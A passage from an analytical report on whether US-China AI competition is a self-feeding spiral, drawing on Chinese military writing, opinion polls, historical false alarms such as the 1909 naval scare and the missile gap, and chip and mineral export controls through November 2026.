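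Their real-world examples come from armed conflicts. After the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan sent troops to its Afghan border and tried to suppress militants at home. That December, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved its troops to the Indian border.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang told President Trump to win the "AI War". Transformer reports that it linked to a letter warning of China's surging AI and setting out a five-point plan. Chinese officials could also read the advertisement, and they might have reasoned that a Pentagon contractor who had attended the inauguration knew the new government's mood. But there is no evidence that it changed any decision in Beijing, and by January 2025 Chinese leaders had already learned far more about Washington's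 intentions from American chip controls.

The theory also has limits that matter for AI. It works only if aggression by one side makes the other more willing to be aggressive. If China backed down when Washington acted tough, a hawkish message would not set off a spiral. An extremist who misjudges the leader at home can also provoke the rival without gaining anything, and Baliga and Sjöström find that this is more likely when tensions are low. Peace campaigners are ineffective in the same game because everyone knows they would call for restraint whatever the facts were, so the other country learns nothing from their appeals.

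### What Chinese strategists learned from American AI

The best evidence on how people in China view American AI comes from military writers. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety articles mentioned the United States, and its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined.

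The first of the 140 articles, published in 1988, described American software for military decisions and made the case for more urgency in China. Chinese interest stayed low until 2015, then grew quickly after two American developments. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, announced the Third Offset, a plan to preserve the American military lead through new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles discussed AlphaGo's use in war. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote elsewhere that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave time to do so.

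That year the White House also published two reports on AI policy. Many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national priority, and China's 2017 plan closely resembled them. American defence circles then took the Chinese plan as the start of a contest, so this is close to one full turn of a spiral. But China had AI programmes before 2016 and would probably have published some kind of plan anyway.

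The writers mostly wanted China to catch up with the United States and did not write of overtaking it. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in practical uses. That contradicts American claims at the time that China had already won. But people who write about military AI usually want more of it, and citing an American threat helps them argue for a bigger budget, just as citing a Chinese threat helps American contractors. The articles are also public, do not state official policy, and almost all predate the chip controls of October 2022.

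Americans have drawn lessons from China in the same way. *The US Factor* notes that they often describe Chinese AI policy as a single master plan run from the top, and that many then ask Washington for a "whole-of-nation" effort of its own. This is mirror-imaging, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge of a rival with their own assumptions. Someone in Washington who is sure that AGI will determine which country leads this century may find it hard to believe that Beijing cares more about factories and hospitals, and may copy a Chinese programme that exists mainly in American reports.

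### Why the fear lasts

Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues call tests of its ability imprecise and often off target. Two governments can therefore study the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. When the evidence is unclear, analysts have reason to favour the more alarming estimate, because wrongly predicting a Chinese breakthrough wastes some money, while missing a real one may lead to an inquiry.

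Many Americans wrongly think China leads the United States in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 people, 36% of American adults thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal, and 33% were not sure. American models were months ahead at the time.

Secrecy adds to the doubt because it hides signs of caution as well as progress. A state that quietly holds back does not reduce its rival's suspicion. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that people may also mistake accidents for attacks. A faulty AI system can behave much like a sabotaged one, and officials who already expect the worst may have little time to find out which it is.

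The programmes that a scare creates also tend to outlast it. A new agency or chip factory has staff, suppliers and a budget to defend, and officials in the rival country judge by the programme rather than the mood that produced it. Chinese authors were still citing the Third Offset in 2020, six years after Hagel's speech. China's 2017 plan made merging civilian and military AI one of its six main tasks and set goals running to 2030, so American officials can keep citing it too.

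National prestige, as well as fear, can keep a contest going. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that found prestige to be an important cause of the race to the moon, and suggests a parallel with AI. Reassurance would do little in a contest for prestige, because each side wants the world to see it win. The same review finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general technology and not a weapon.

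Each side's alarm also weakens the people in the other country who argue for caution. Xiao explains that anyone who proposes cooperation during a race seems to be giving away an advantage. Two of the Chinese military authors, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the army, but few of the other articles agreed with them. The American AI Action Plan seems to have weakened advocates of caution in China, judging by the complaint at the 2025 Shanghai conference about its opening line. One complaint isn't enough to tell how much influence Chinese safety advocates lost, and work on official safety guidance there has continued.

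### Does talk of a race make people want one?

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of an American survey from 2018, tested this with an experiment. The researchers told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly chose some respondents to read one of three short news articles. One argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. Another warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's good. All respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

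Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed respondents' views, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Respondents in general weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many Americans, then, saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, which weakens the claim that talk of a race turns the public against cooperation.

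The experiment can't show what talk of a race does, though, because even the people who read no article were first told that a race was beginning. The call to stay ahead may have failed because the introduction had already influenced respondents, or because they had heard the argument before. Oddly, Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, though both mentioned catastrophic war. The result may depend on the messenger or the exact words, and the experiment needs repeating.

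Fear of AI does not reliably make people want less military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, that asked about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. People who saw it as risky were also more supportive, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps some of them think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army should have it. The survey measured an association, so it can't confirm this explanation.

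American voters seem more cautious than the race narrative suggests. When the polling company Change Research made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the lead might pass to China (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* does suggest that people want to win, but in Pew's survey only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats). Pressure from voters therefore seems a weaker cause of any spiral than the beliefs of officials and their advisers.

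### What if the rival really is hostile?

The argument so far assumes that both governments would rather hold back. Supporters of a tough policy can reply that Beijing would not, so American restraint would only help it pull ahead. In the arming game, a state whose cost of arming is below 1 arms whatever its rival does. Holding back against such a state loses 9, while arming loses 3. Arming against a rival that would have held back loses only 2, so a government that can't tell which kind of rival it faces has good reason to err on the side of arming.

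The Chinese evidence does not rule this out. An army that wants to catch up may later want to overtake, and Hu's fear of falling behind for ever is also a reason to seize a lead. Chinese interest in military AI began decades before American executives started talking about a race. A confident prediction of peace can also undermine peace if it encourages a hostile state to act aggressively.

But a tough policy need not include a rush to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without one. Its lead also lets it wait before arming. If the United States is so far ahead that it would lose 5 instead of 9 from a surprise, it need not arm until the chance of China arming reaches 50%. China, which has fewer chips and more to lose from a surprise, would still arm at a 25% chance of the United States arming. Because China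 would arm at a lower probability, American threats and boasts may do more to start a race than Chinese ones.

Once both sides are arming, it is hard to tell a frightened moderate from a determined hawk, because both do the same things. The hawk is more likely to keep arming when it believes the other side is holding back. Gathering China's scarce chips into one secret project would therefore be strong evidence of hostile intent if Beijing did it while American developers were visibly slowing down. If Beijing did it only after Washington had launched a crash programme, fear would explain it just as well.

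The record so far is mixed. Beijing pushed its companies to match Anthropic's Mythos only after the model existed, and it has not concentrated its chips on AGI, which suggests that it reacts to American advances. Under the Busan truce it also paused its ban on selling three minerals to the United States, so it will trade restraint for restraint in some areas. But Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip just after Washington had allowed sales again. If the rivalry were a simple spiral, it would have eased then. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that the permission would last, but they now seem set on self-reliance in chips even if Washington withdraws its controls. Fear of those controls probably helped to create that policy.

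### What could calm a spiral?

Promises alone do little to reassure a rival, since a state that planned to race would also promise not to. An action is more convincing if it would hurt a racer much more than a state that meant to hold back. A legal limit on the most powerful training runs would be an example if foreigners could check it. Messages between the two leaders can sometimes do more good than messages from outsiders. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that leaders' messages can reduce conflict by helping to separate tougher leaders from those willing to live in peace.

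Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its word, lowers suspicion and reduces the harm from misplaced trust. Suppose that inspectors would catch a secret programme early enough to cut the loss from 9 to 5. A state would then arm at 50% suspicion instead of 25%, so a warning that raised its suspicion to 40% would no longer lead it to arm. The inspectors could miss some violations as long as they left the state enough time to respond.

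Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is well suited to verifiable arms control. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and they would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. According to the account they cite, arms control usually fails when inspections that would prove a state is complying would also reveal too many of its secrets. They think this problem is manageable here because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be integrated into the economy.

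Their assumption looks weaker now because the developers closest to superintelligence in 2026 are companies that sell AI to millions of people and use their own models to build the next ones. A data centre that serves customers can also be used for research, so an inspector would need to see what is running inside it. Katzke and Futerman admit that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. AI might help with some of this. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could monitor arms control agreements, though each government would first have to trust it.

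Xiao proposes starting with steps that don't require much trust. American and Chinese experts could compare methods for testing AI safety, agree on what technical terms mean and rehearse how to respond when an AI system fails. The two governments could also set up a channel for discussing AI incidents whose cause is unclear, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Officials who suspected an attack on a power grid could then ask the other side about it before striking back.

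## Have false alarms started technology races before?

Governments have hurried before because they overestimated a rival's speed or interest. Four examples are the British naval scare of 1909, the American atomic bomb project, the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, and the Western reaction to a Japanese computer project in the 1980s. In each case it matters who raised the alarm, what they stood to gain, how much of it was true, and what the rival did next. Historians remember some alarms because they proved false, so as a check this section also covers the alarm over German rearmament in the 1930s, which was right.

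### The naval scare of 1909

Britain relied on its navy to prevent invasion and protect its food imports, and it aimed to outnumber the next two naval powers combined in modern battleships. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts (the newest type of battleship) by spring 1912, when Britain would have 18. In late 1908 they learned that German yards had received orders for two large ships months ahead of schedule and were already collecting materials. If ships begun early were also finished early, Germany might have 17 by spring 1912, and possibly 21.

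The navy's senior admirals threatened to resign unless Britain built more ships, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government, which had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before, agreed to eight.

Germany had ten dreadnoughts in spring 1912. The reports of early orders were true, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval ministry, admitted this in March 1909. He said he had wanted a better price, and that one yard had started early to avoid dismissing workers. But the ships still took the usual three years or more to build. British officers had toured German shipyards and gun factories and admired the equipment, but they seem to have missed the late deliveries of armour plate and the hasty design changes that slowed construction.

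H. H. Mulliner, managing director of Coventry Ordnance Works, has been blamed for the scare. From 1906 he warned officials that the German arms manufacturer Krupp was expanding its gun works. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a campaign group's account, notes that his new gun plant was standing idle and says his meeting with ministers on 3 March 1909 had a profound effect on policy. Seligmann's archival evidence suggests he had less influence. The Admiralty already knew about Krupp's expansion, and one senior officer had asked for confirmation of Mulliner's claims from "an unprejudiced source". The admirals had also signed their warning in January, weeks before the meeting.

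They relied more on the naval attaché in Berlin and on Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a director of Vickers. Dawson walked across the ice in front of a shipyard in Danzig that had refused to admit him, and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He was right about that, but Vickers was a leading supplier of warships and guns, so he had as much to gain from a bigger navy as Mulliner did. The Admiralty probably trusted him because he had served in it.

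Germany also had a lobby, the Navy League, which industrialists including Krupp had backed since 1898. It campaigned for a larger fleet and could cite British warship building as its reason.

The Germans did not speed up their shipbuilding in reply, but the scare left each side less willing to believe the other. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, defended the extra ships by saying that "we must have a large margin against lying". In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister for the navy, proposed a year's pause in shipbuilding, and Tirpitz dismissed the idea as another dishonest manoeuvre like the Mulliner scare. The two countries went to war in 1914, but the war began in the Balkans and Britain entered it when Germany invaded Belgium, so the scare was at most one of many causes.

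### The atomic bomb

Physicists who had fled Nazi-ruled Europe, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, urged the American government to study atomic bombs because they feared that Hitler would get one. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, as the United States was moving from research to production. Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence on German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American programme.

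The assumption was reasonable, since German scientists knew most of the same physics. But around the time Compton was writing, their government decided that a bomb would cost too much and that nobody else was likely to build one during the war either.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy working for a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied that the Allies could not rely on this conclusion while a German bomb remained possible. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, reported, based on captured papers and laboratories, that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. According to another article on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the German project in 1945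 was less advanced than the American one had been at the end of 1942.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter a German bomb, and he resigned once he learned that there would not be one. Wellerstein calls him the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons that scientists who shared his doubts gave for staying. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the other scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

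Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He published this about 40 years later and did not vouch for the exact words. Still, the aim had clearly moved by 1944 from deterring a German bomb to using an American one, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two on Japan, which had none. The programme began as a race against Germany but helped to start another with the Soviet Union, an American ally when the project started, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

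### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts began to fear that by about 1961 Moscow would have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The table compares the forecasts in an intelligence estimate of early 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets had. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, is the source for both.

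| Date | Soviet launchers in place | Forecast agreed by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

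Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, so the analysts reasonably expected Moscow to deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and hard to handle, and Soviet leaders chose to build a few and wait for a better model. By April 1960 American officials had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts had also calculated that a large programme could need up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that should have been visible. They attributed the lack of evidence partly to the large areas that American spy planes had not photographed.

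Each service's forecast of Soviet missile numbers served its budget interests. In August 1960 Air Force intelligence predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, which supported its case for more American missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan argued that the Army and Navy had selfish reasons too, since neither wanted the money to go to the Air Force's missiles. For that reason few people took their forecasts seriously, although they were the closest to the truth.

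Contractors gained as well. According to Time, President Eisenhower privately suspected that overzealous missile makers were stirring up demand, and a vice president of the company that built the Atlas missile gave a speech that seemed to confirm his suspicion. Many of the people who raised the alarm believed what they said. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before he joined the CIA, told the panel that the industry thought the Soviets had outgunned the United States. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force misread the data and did not mean to mislead anyone.

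The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the alarmists their strongest support by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was hiding Soviet weakness. The historian Tim Naftali told the panel that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, and that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers. A spy in the Pentagon gave Moscow access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could see that the bluff was working.

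Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but could not explain why without revealing his spy planes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody had told Kennedy the truth.

Satellite photographs, first taken in August 1960, and a Soviet colonel who spied for the West settled the matter. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), dated that September, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year, partly because it took Moscow's bluff as evidence and argued that its "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability".

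By then the American programmes no longer depended on the belief in a missile gap. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the Soviet successes of 1957 had started or sped up. Naftali says that Kennedy, once he knew the gap was false, asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many missiles, and the answer was political. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said the United States had 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 missiles on submarines.

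In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the American build-up in numbers, though they expected it to offset the build-up by other means. Later in the decade, Moscow built missiles quickly. An American paper held by the National Security Archive shows that the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have 660 to 1,000 land-based missiles by 1971. The American build-up may have prompted this, but Kaplan notes that others think Moscow would have done it anyway.

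Ending the false alarm was dangerous too. In late 1961 a senior American official said publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali says Khrushchev could no longer frighten Washington with imaginary missiles, so he applied pressure all over the world instead. Naftali thinks this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Historians give other reasons for the crisis, including Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba. But if Naftali is right, the Americans made a weak rival more reckless by exposing its weakness, and a private message might have been safer.

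### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. The race between Japan and the United States was the closest in subject to the present one, though the two countries were allies. Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in several industries, and CIA briefing papers from 1983 list the project as one of three national programmes behind Japan's ambition to lead in supercomputers.

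The alarm spread quickly, and many people had something to gain from it. European officials who attended the project's conference went home believing that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers, according to AIST's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. The European Commission set up the ESPRIT research programme, and Britain set up the Alvey Programme. In the United States, companies formed a joint research consortium, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Program. Researchers who had long wanted more money for computing could now cite a foreign threat. An American paper of the time, later published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), said that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

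Japan's project spent $400 million and missed many of its ambitious goals. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a news report that San José State University reproduces. Japanese officials had announced what they hoped to achieve, without hiding a failure or bluffing about a success, and foreigners had treated that hope as a forecast. Americans sometimes treat China's AI plans as forecasts too.

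No country came close to war. The United States imposed tariffs on some Japanese electronics in 1987, but over a separate dispute about memory chips. The Western programmes did some good, because they paid for research and, in Europe, helped companies and universities from different countries learn to work together. Responding to a false alarm by funding research at home costs a government much less than responding by buying missiles.

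### An alarm that was right

In the early 1930s Churchill, then out of office, warned Parliament that Germany was secretly building an air force, which the peace treaty of 1919 forbade. His warning resembled the false alarms in several ways. He used confidential figures from friendly officials, some of which were too high, and aircraft manufacturers stood to gain. Hitler also exaggerated, telling British ministers in March 1935 that his air force already equalled Britain's. But two months later the British government admitted that it had badly underestimated how fast Germany would build.

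Germany did intend to fight. Britain expanded its air force late, but had enough modern fighters to survive the German air attacks of 1940. Nobody seriously argues that British rearmament caused the war, and a faster start might have helped. Anyone who dismissed every warning that came from people with a stake in the matter, or that contained inflated numbers, would have dismissed the warning about Germany.

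Physical evidence distinguished the real threat from the false alarms. By 1935 Germany was openly training pilots, building aircraft in large numbers and conscripting soldiers. In 1943 British intelligence looked for the factories that a German atomic bomb would need and found none. In 1960 American analysts looked for Soviet launch sites and found almost none. Both times, cautious officials refused to rely on this lack of evidence. They had some reason to, because the searchers could not see everything and a mistake might have been fatal. But the search results were better evidence than the boasts and guesses that suggested a threat.

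The 1930s also help to explain the error of the late 1950s. Naftali thinks Americans judged Khrushchev by what they had learned from Hitler, and assumed that a dictator who made threats felt strong. Because people had ignored the alarm in the 1930s, they were quicker to accept the next one.

### Did the races lead to war?

The five cases can't show how often a technology race ends in war. Britain and Germany fought five years after the naval scare, and again in 1939. The United States was already at war with Germany when it began to build the bomb. The missile gap and the Fifth Generation project led to no war between the rivals. The cases are also a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous, and a scare that officials quietly dismissed would leave historians little to write about.

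The cases that ended peacefully may not be a good guide to the United States and China. Washington and Moscow came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and if events had gone slightly differently, the missile gap would count among the cases that ended in war. Japan and the United States stayed at peace partly because they were allies, which China and the United States are not. The cases do show that a false alarm can start large programmes, that these tend to continue after the alarm ends, and that a scare can damage later attempts at restraint, as it did in 1912.

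### How far AI fits the pattern

In 1909 and 1960 governments were the only customers for battleships and ICBMs, so they could have ended those races by cancelling orders. AI companies sell to the public and would keep competing with each other even if the US government stopped worrying about China.

In 1960 the government had the best information, but Eisenhower could not share it. Now that private companies lead in AI, they know the most about their own unreleased models and about attempts to copy them, and officials partly depend on what the companies choose to report. Anthropic's complaints about Chinese copying may well be accurate, as Dawson's report from Danzig was, but the government needs its own means of checking. CAISI does some of this checking for models that are already public.

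Satellites could disprove the missile gap because launchers are large and stay in one place, but they can't show how capable an AI model is. In one respect the evidence on China is still better than anything Eisenhower had, because Chinese companies publish most of their models and anyone can test them. Those tests keep finding that Chinese models are several months behind American ones. There is much less evidence about military AI and models that companies don't release, and a rival can still bluff, as Z.ai did when it announced that it had matched Mythos.

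Better evidence has not corrected public opinion. Voters who believed in the missile gap in 1960 had not seen the reconnaissance photographs. Today the United States leads on public AI tests, but far more Americans think China is ahead than think the United States is.

AI also leaves less time to correct a mistake. American intelligence took nearly four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to establish that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. AI developers in both countries would release several new models in that time.

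## Have chip and mineral restrictions become a self-feeding tech war?

Chip and mineral restrictions have become a partly self-feeding tech war. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration widened its controls on chip technology and chipmaking equipment, and the next day Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But both governments have also imposed restrictions for reasons other than retaliation, and they have paused some of the harshest ones.

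### Who was answering whom, 2022 to 2025

The United States imposed chip controls in October 2022 to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, not in response to a Chinese restriction. It then worked with the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of the machines, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also banned shipments of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly address whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips, because companies there built data centres and sold the computing power to Chinese customers.

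China's December 2024 mineral ban is the clearest case of one government responding to the other. Beijing had no new dispute over gallium that week, and VOA notes that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for Biden's chip rules.

The next exchange began with a trade dispute that had little to do with AI. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on goods from most of the world, and China responded by putting seven rare earths under export control. The controls still affected chipmakers and arms manufacturers. In late September Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and in October Beijing widened its rare-earth controls.

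Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month. For one year, Beijing suspended the new rare-earth rules and the ban on selling the three minerals to the United States. Both sides also eased tariffs. Washington chose to bargain after China showed that it could hurt American industry within weeks.

After that, neither government followed the pattern of a simple spiral. Within days of the summit, Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. In December 2025 Trump loosened American controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress calculated to be almost six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese authorities then kept their own companies from buying it. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in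 June that American companies would no longer dominate the Chinese chip market, whatever Washington permitted.

### November 2026

The rule BIS released on 15 November closed the rental gap left by the 2023 rule. Since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad has needed a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at about 760 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

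China had imposed no new restriction on the United States that autumn, so American officials were responding to what Chinese companies had been renting. They were also divided. The BIS (2026) announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, interprets the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule at all. The scandal at Nvidia probably affected the rule's timing.

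China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause on the mineral ban expire on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the pause for two months. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced that it would buy 50 Boeing aircraft. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

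The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on a large share of Chinese goods. Although this followed a conciliatory gesture, *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, traces the tariff to a Supreme Court ruling of 20 February that struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. Three weeks after the ruling, the administration opened an investigation into excess factory capacity in 16 economies, including the European Union and Japan, to find another legal basis for tariffs. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026), Beijing had already agreed to accept a 20% level. The threat to raise the tariff to 40% if talks fail is new, and HK01 interprets the timing as an attempt to gain leverage before the G20 meeting in Miami.

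China's robot controls of 30 November are harder to classify. The Straits Times calls them a tit-for-tat move, because the United States had restricted some foreign robots in July. *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, attributes them to national security and interests and non-proliferation obligations, and mentions reconnaissance and bomb disposal among the robots' military uses. Limiting exports would be an odd way to retaliate, since the United States had just made it harder for Chinese robots to enter its market. The controls also hurt Chinese companies. Shares in Unitree, which earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, fell by up to 9.2%. China made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, and it probably wants to keep control of the joints, software and designs behind them, much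 as the United States does with chips.

### A loop of loopholes

Most American tightening since 2022 was a response to Chinese workarounds. Officials restricted chip sales, Chinese companies found legal or illegal ways around the rules, and officials widened the rules to cover them. The 2023 rule covered shipments through third countries, and the 2026 rule covered renting chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other businesses in South-East Asia.

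This process can feed itself without any Chinese retaliation. Each new rule makes the remaining routes more valuable to Chinese developers, and their use of those routes gives Washington grounds for the next rule. An obvious candidate for the next rule is data centres inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. Supporters of tighter controls in Congress want to make buyers prove where their chips are and to press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

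Retaliation over minerals has worked differently, helping to bring about a truce in 2025. But it has not made the United States withdraw its main chip controls, and China did not use it in November 2026. Minerals have so far let China limit how far the United States goes, while the chip rules keep expanding within that limit.

### What the controls have cost China

The Institute for Progress forecast in October 2026 that China's compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). Chips rented abroad would account for 2.8 million of that total, up from one million, and smuggled chips for another 7%. About 65% of China's compute would still come from American-designed chips.

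By these figures, renting supplies a little over a fifth of Chinese compute today. ChinaTalk, using its own model, also estimates roughly a fifth, but a third, or about 1.2 million H100s, when counting only the large clusters that developers need to train the most advanced models. The November rule therefore affects the part of China's supply that matters most for catching up.

ChinaTalk measures the effect by how much later China reaches a given level of compute. For every tenth of the rented compute that the rule actually stops, it estimates a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set China back by more than five months. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would be shorter, since developers can still copy American models and learn from published research.

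The rule's effectiveness depends on enforcement. Data centres need no licence for chips that only run "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which video or product to show next. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could describe a lot of its computing as recommendation, and officials would have to check whether it was.

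Earlier rules did not prevent large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is fairly secure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Institute for Progress's 7% would come to about 600,000 H100s at the end of 2027, slightly below Epoch AI's middle estimate for two years earlier. Unless smuggling is about to slow sharply, one of these two estimates is substantially wrong.

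Chinese companies have lost supply. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. Another part of the new rule closes one way for factories to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, so TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot wanted to rent clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly to serve its users.

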